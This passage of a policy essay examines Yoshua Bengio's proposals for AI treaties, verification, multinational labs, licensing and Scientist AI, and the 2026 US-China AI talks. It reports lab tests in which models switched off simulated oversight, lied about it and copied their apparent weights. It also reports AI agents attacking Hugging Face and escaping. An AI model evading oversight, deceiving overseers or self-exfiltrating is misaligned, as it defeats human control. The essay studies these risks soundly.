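Inspection could also expose things that governments and companies want to hide. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with special hardware. That could help limit AI weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, since a civilian system can escape too.

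Baker and colleagues suggest a more direct answer, in which inspectors run their tests on a sealed computer that releases only a small amount of information, such as whether a model passed. The country under inspection would control what leaves the room, while the inspectors would supply and secure the machines. This seems workable for a test both sides have agreed on in advance, but it is harder when inspectors find something suspicious and need to look more closely.

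Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that mistrust is a reason to have verification. She wants the two governments to agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, that would oblige them to slow or pause particular work before a dangerous ability appeared. Verification would only have to be good enough that cheating would not be worth the risk.

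The invented example of racing and restraint supports her. If verification cut the chance that China secretly cheats from one in two to one in ten, the threshold for L, the harm from losing control, would fall from about 4.9 to about 2.2. That is not far above 1.75, the threshold for an agreement that nobody breaks.

Bengio generally responds to these difficulties with "defense in depth," which means using many imperfect protections so that one may work where another fails. This is sensible and fits the evidence that each method has different weaknesses. But this approach leaves open what to do when several protections fail for the same reason, and which of them would still work once training needed few chips. In his discussion of treaties, Bengio also does not say what should happen to a country caught cheating. Baker and colleagues list options ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and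 physical attacks, some of which could start the kind of conflict a treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Laboratories that belong to several countries

Bengio also wants to change who builds the most powerful AI. In 2023 he expanded on the network of non-profit laboratories he had described to the Senate. Democracies would pay for most of it, and an umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories and perhaps pool their computing power. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods secret. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. They would probably share some safety methods with every country, including non-democracies.

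Bengio wanted the laboratories to defend people against a rogue AI by building a more intelligent one. They would therefore have to work at the frontier, which would make it even harder to convince Beijing that they were purely defensive.

By October 2024 Bengio had gone well beyond countermeasures and was asking what kind of multilateral organization should develop AGI and superintelligence. His model was CERN, the European physics laboratory, which governments created by treaty. CERN follows the laws of its host countries, and those countries have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

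In November 2025 he and 28 co-authors made a more commercial case for sharing development in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Middle powers such as Canada, France and Japan have money and talent but far less computing power. They must therefore either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners might cut them off or steal their data, or use less AI and fall behind. Bengio and his co-authors recommend that these countries pool computing power, data and researchers to build their own frontier models together. The countries could compete on reliability, which the co-authors consider an unmet need in high-value industries.

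It is doubtful whether they could keep up. On these figures, all countries outside the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the world's computing power, less than China has alone. Europe's share had fallen from 12 percent at the start of 2023, according to Aventine's *The Fight to Keep AI from Becoming a Two-Nation Technology* (2026). The Blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leaders, but many of those who come from elsewhere may not want to leave California.

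Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, think the gap is too large to close. They advise middle powers to align with one superpower and to control something it needs, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines. Leicht also expects members of a coalition to fight over who controls the technology. Bengio told Aventine that middle powers should at least try, if only "to flex the muscle of joint governance."

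If the coalition succeeded, it could make the race worse. The argument that countries face a choice between dependence and weakness is much like Washington's argument for racing. Abecassis and colleagues want the coalition to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, which would add another competitor with its own reasons to hurry. Bengio also reasoned in 2023 that the risk of a rogue AI grows with the number of people who have access to such systems.

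As a way to slow the race, the coalition makes sense only if its members bind themselves to the rules they want the superpowers to accept. It could still help if it accepted limits before it caught up. For instance, it might let inspectors test flexHEG chips in its data centers, which would give Washington and Beijing a working system to copy. The better argument for the coalition is that it would make it harder for one government to hold all the power.

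### Proving that a system is safe

At the UN in September 2026, Bengio asked for rules that governments could begin to adopt without waiting for new chips. Developers would need a license, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. They would have to report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system. They would also have to carry liability insurance.

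Incident reports would give other countries early warning of failures like the attack on Hugging Face. Insurance would make careless companies pay more, at least for harms that an insurer can estimate and afford to cover. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so protection against the worst risks would depend mostly on licenses. But Bengio pointed out in 2023 that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who run them may become too powerful.

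Strict licensing would also halt work on superintelligence for now, because if nobody knows how to control such a system, no developer can prove that it is safe to train. A country that adopted this rule alone would be the only one slowing down, so the rule needs an international agreement. It also needs somebody to find a design that could be proven safe.

Bengio's candidate is Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues described in February 2025 and which LawZero is developing. It would only try to understand the world, while most companies are building agents that pursue goals in it. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Because Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, it should have no reason to deceive people or resist being turned off. It could help scientists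 with research and monitor other AI systems, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

The main criticism is that it may come too late. In 2024 Bengio wanted safe methods ready before any company reached AGI, but in his UN speech two years later he still spoke of working toward AI that demonstrably stays under human control. Companies have less reason to fund it because, as he has acknowledged, an AI unable to act on its own would have far fewer commercial uses. A good guard must also predict the effects of an agent's actions, and he has conceded that better prediction of harm requires more capable AI, which could be dangerous if it spread. LawZero therefore has to catch up with much richer companies while keeping some of its progress from them. Without an agreement that slows those companies down, they could easily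 reach AGI before LawZero has safe methods ready.

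## Working with China: the safety report, the scientists' dialogues and the 2026 summit

An agreement to slow those companies down would have to include China, and there is now some evidence of how far the US and China will cooperate. Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, have worked together on AI safety since 2023 and have agreed on things that no AI system should be able to do. Their governments have been slower to cooperate. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to slow down or allow laboratory inspections.

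### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and the governments there asked for a shared report on the science, with Bengio as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, one on AI capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

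Governments nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, including China, had a nominee on the panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition but not for 2026.

The Chinese government took part in the 2026 edition and the American government did not, but the list of reviewers includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft and no Chinese AI company. A treaty would need both governments and the companies of both countries. Two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers to the report alongside Hinton and Russell.

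Even China's nomination is not an endorsement. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments or of Bengio.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that humans would lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the ability. Agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of what they were doing. They also could not reliably carry out key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

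In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One had copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new server. The length of tasks that AI agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The report did not take a side between experts who called loss of control implausible and those who thought it could end in human extinction.

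Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents carried out their coordinated attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the report's view that agents could not yet operate on their own for long. The attack was not a loss of control as the report defines it, because that requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

The writers also describe the pressure that Bengio's second premise depends on. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Countries may face the same trade-off, "particularly if they perceive other countries as not adopting comparable measures." These incentives give some support to the premise, but the writers do not estimate how much danger a race adds. They also list drawbacks of international coordination, including slow negotiations, less national sovereignty and less room to experiment with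 different rules.

The safety reports give governments evidence but make no policy recommendations, and the advisory panel gives technical feedback without endorsing any approach to regulation. This was probably necessary to have China, India and the European Union on one panel, since their governments would have been unlikely to agree on a text that told them what to do. It also lets a government nominate a scientist without committing itself to anything.

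Bengio's own views go further than the report's. At the launch he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that "we can't be in total denial about those risks." Licenses, a treaty and shared laboratories are his proposals, not those of the hundred or so experts who contributed. The experts call alignment an open scientific problem, which gives good support to his first premise. His third premise is that a superintelligence outside human control would harm every country. He considers this settled, but the experts report that it is disputed.

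### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are freer to make recommendations because they are unofficial and participants speak for themselves. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists three more, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

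The Ditchley participants asked governments to "rein in reckless competition." They wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. They proposed registering highly capable models, monitoring large data centers and requiring independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

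In Beijing in March 2024 they said what the red lines should be. No AI system should be able to do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
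- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

As checks, they proposed that countries register large training runs and that international auditors decide whether each country's rules were good enough. Countries that fell short would lose access to global markets, much as Bengio had suggested to the Senate. The statement covers emergencies in less detail, mainly asking that governments be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.

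Emergencies became a main subject in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. Developers would have to make a strong case that a highly capable model was safe before deploying it. Governments and philanthropists would fund independent research into verification, so that states could check developers' claims and perhaps each other's. Under a longer version in Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would show their own governments that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later set standards for verifying that each country enforced this.

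Bengio signed the statements from Ditchley, Beijing and Venice. They closely match his own program, which he helped write into them, but Yao and Zhang signed them too.

Hinton and Yao led the Shanghai meeting. By then the participants thought that some systems were already showing the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. They asked for red lines that were defined by how systems behave and specific enough to verify, and for a technical body to work out common tests. This improved on the Beijing list, which used words like "unduly" and "substantially" that two hostile governments could easily dispute.

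A year later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to crossing, and may have crossed, two of the Beijing lines, on cyberattacks and deception. Nobody had the authority to do what the statements asked for. It is useful to know that scientists from rival countries can agree on where the lines should be, but reaching agreement was always easier than putting it into effect.

### The United Nations panel

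Bengio has a more official role as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the safety report, the panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and its 40 members serve as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States against.

In July all UN members gathered in Geneva for their first meeting devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Bengio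 hopes for a treaty that covers every country, which would need these governments' support.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The two governments had already discussed AI under President Biden. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first AI talks of Trump's presidency that September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

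Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces what each government announced afterward, and the two texts agree on the substance:

- The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due in November.
- They agreed to set up a channel between them for AI incidents.

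CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. But China's version uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, because he dislikes the word "artificial," so the name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

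The incident channel is the more useful of the two. Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But as of mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether an attack like the one in July would qualify. Beijing would have had good reason to want to know about that attack, because American agents had broken into a company with users all over the world. But OpenAI and the White House would have had reasons not to tell a rival, that same week, how the agents had got out.

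### What followed

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent saying the dialogue had begun. Five days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not undertake major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement, but it reports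 Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails," a phrase that neither Bessent nor Xinhua used.

A rule about military decisions would be worth having, but it falls short of what Bengio wants. It would govern who may order an attack without limiting what AI systems companies train. It would also be very hard to check. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice would still count as involved in every decision, and foreign inspectors are unlikely to be there to watch.

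On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether scientists can move governments

The obvious objection to the dialogues is that scientists cannot bind states. Defenders usually answer by citing the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward and helped prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The Beijing statement appeals similarly to that period.

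The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 has simpler explanations than the scientists' dialogues, although the Venice participants had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. The Hugging Face attack had just shown why such a channel might be needed. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, called for secure channels between governments and infrastructure operators in the week of the summit, and Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the state dinner, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Company leaders probably had more influence on Trump than any statement by professors.

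The scientists may matter more now. The governments have a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks, but no public definition of an incident or agreed list of risks. The Beijing red lines and the Shanghai work on making them testable could supply both. Bengio is unusually well placed to help, since he knows the Chinese scientists and chairs or co-chairs the two main international assessments. He can help less on the American side, where the government has withdrawn from one of those assessments and voted against the other.

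### Whether Beijing means it

A second objection is that Chinese scientists who attend such meetings may not reflect their government's policy. Yao and Zhang are not officials, and people who worry about AI are the most likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. But they are not outsiders either, and Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. China's leaders also now use much the same language as the scientists about the need for human control. The day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. At the September summit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." A few days later, Beijing called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

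China has also nominated a scientist to the safety report, supported the UN panel and issued a national framework for AI safety, now in its second version. In international bodies, at least, the United States has recently been harder to persuade to take part, which is a problem for a race argument that treats Beijing as the obstacle to cooperation.

China has given up little by doing any of this. A country that is behind gives up less by calling for restraint than the leader would, and it gains something if the leader listens. Beijing could also require its laboratories to publish safety test results without waiting for Washington. As of 2025, most of the leading ones had not published any. China is also competing diplomatically. It signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times found Chinese state media and commentators attributing Washington's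 interest in talks to fear of falling behind, and American hawks would say much the same about Beijing's interest.

The most serious objection is that talks may serve as cover for racing. Both governments can point to a dialogue when voters or allies worry about AI, and carry on as before. Bessent came close to describing such an arrangement. He said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell who has written on the AGI race, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition," which made strong joint action very difficult.

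Countries can negotiate in good faith while competing. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles while building more of them, and some of those limits held. But they were negotiating about numbers of missiles, and the AI dialogue has no comparable subject yet. A limit on the size of training runs would be one, as would a joint test of monitoring equipment in one data center in each country, which the two sides could try without trusting each other. China's statements show that it is willing to talk, but until somebody makes such an offer, there is no way of knowing whether it would accept inspectors.

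Bengio's plan for checking chips may become less useful with delay, because it works best while a few manufacturers supply everyone. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, a treaty that relies on controls inside the chips will need Chinese factories to install them and American inspectors to be satisfied that they have done so.
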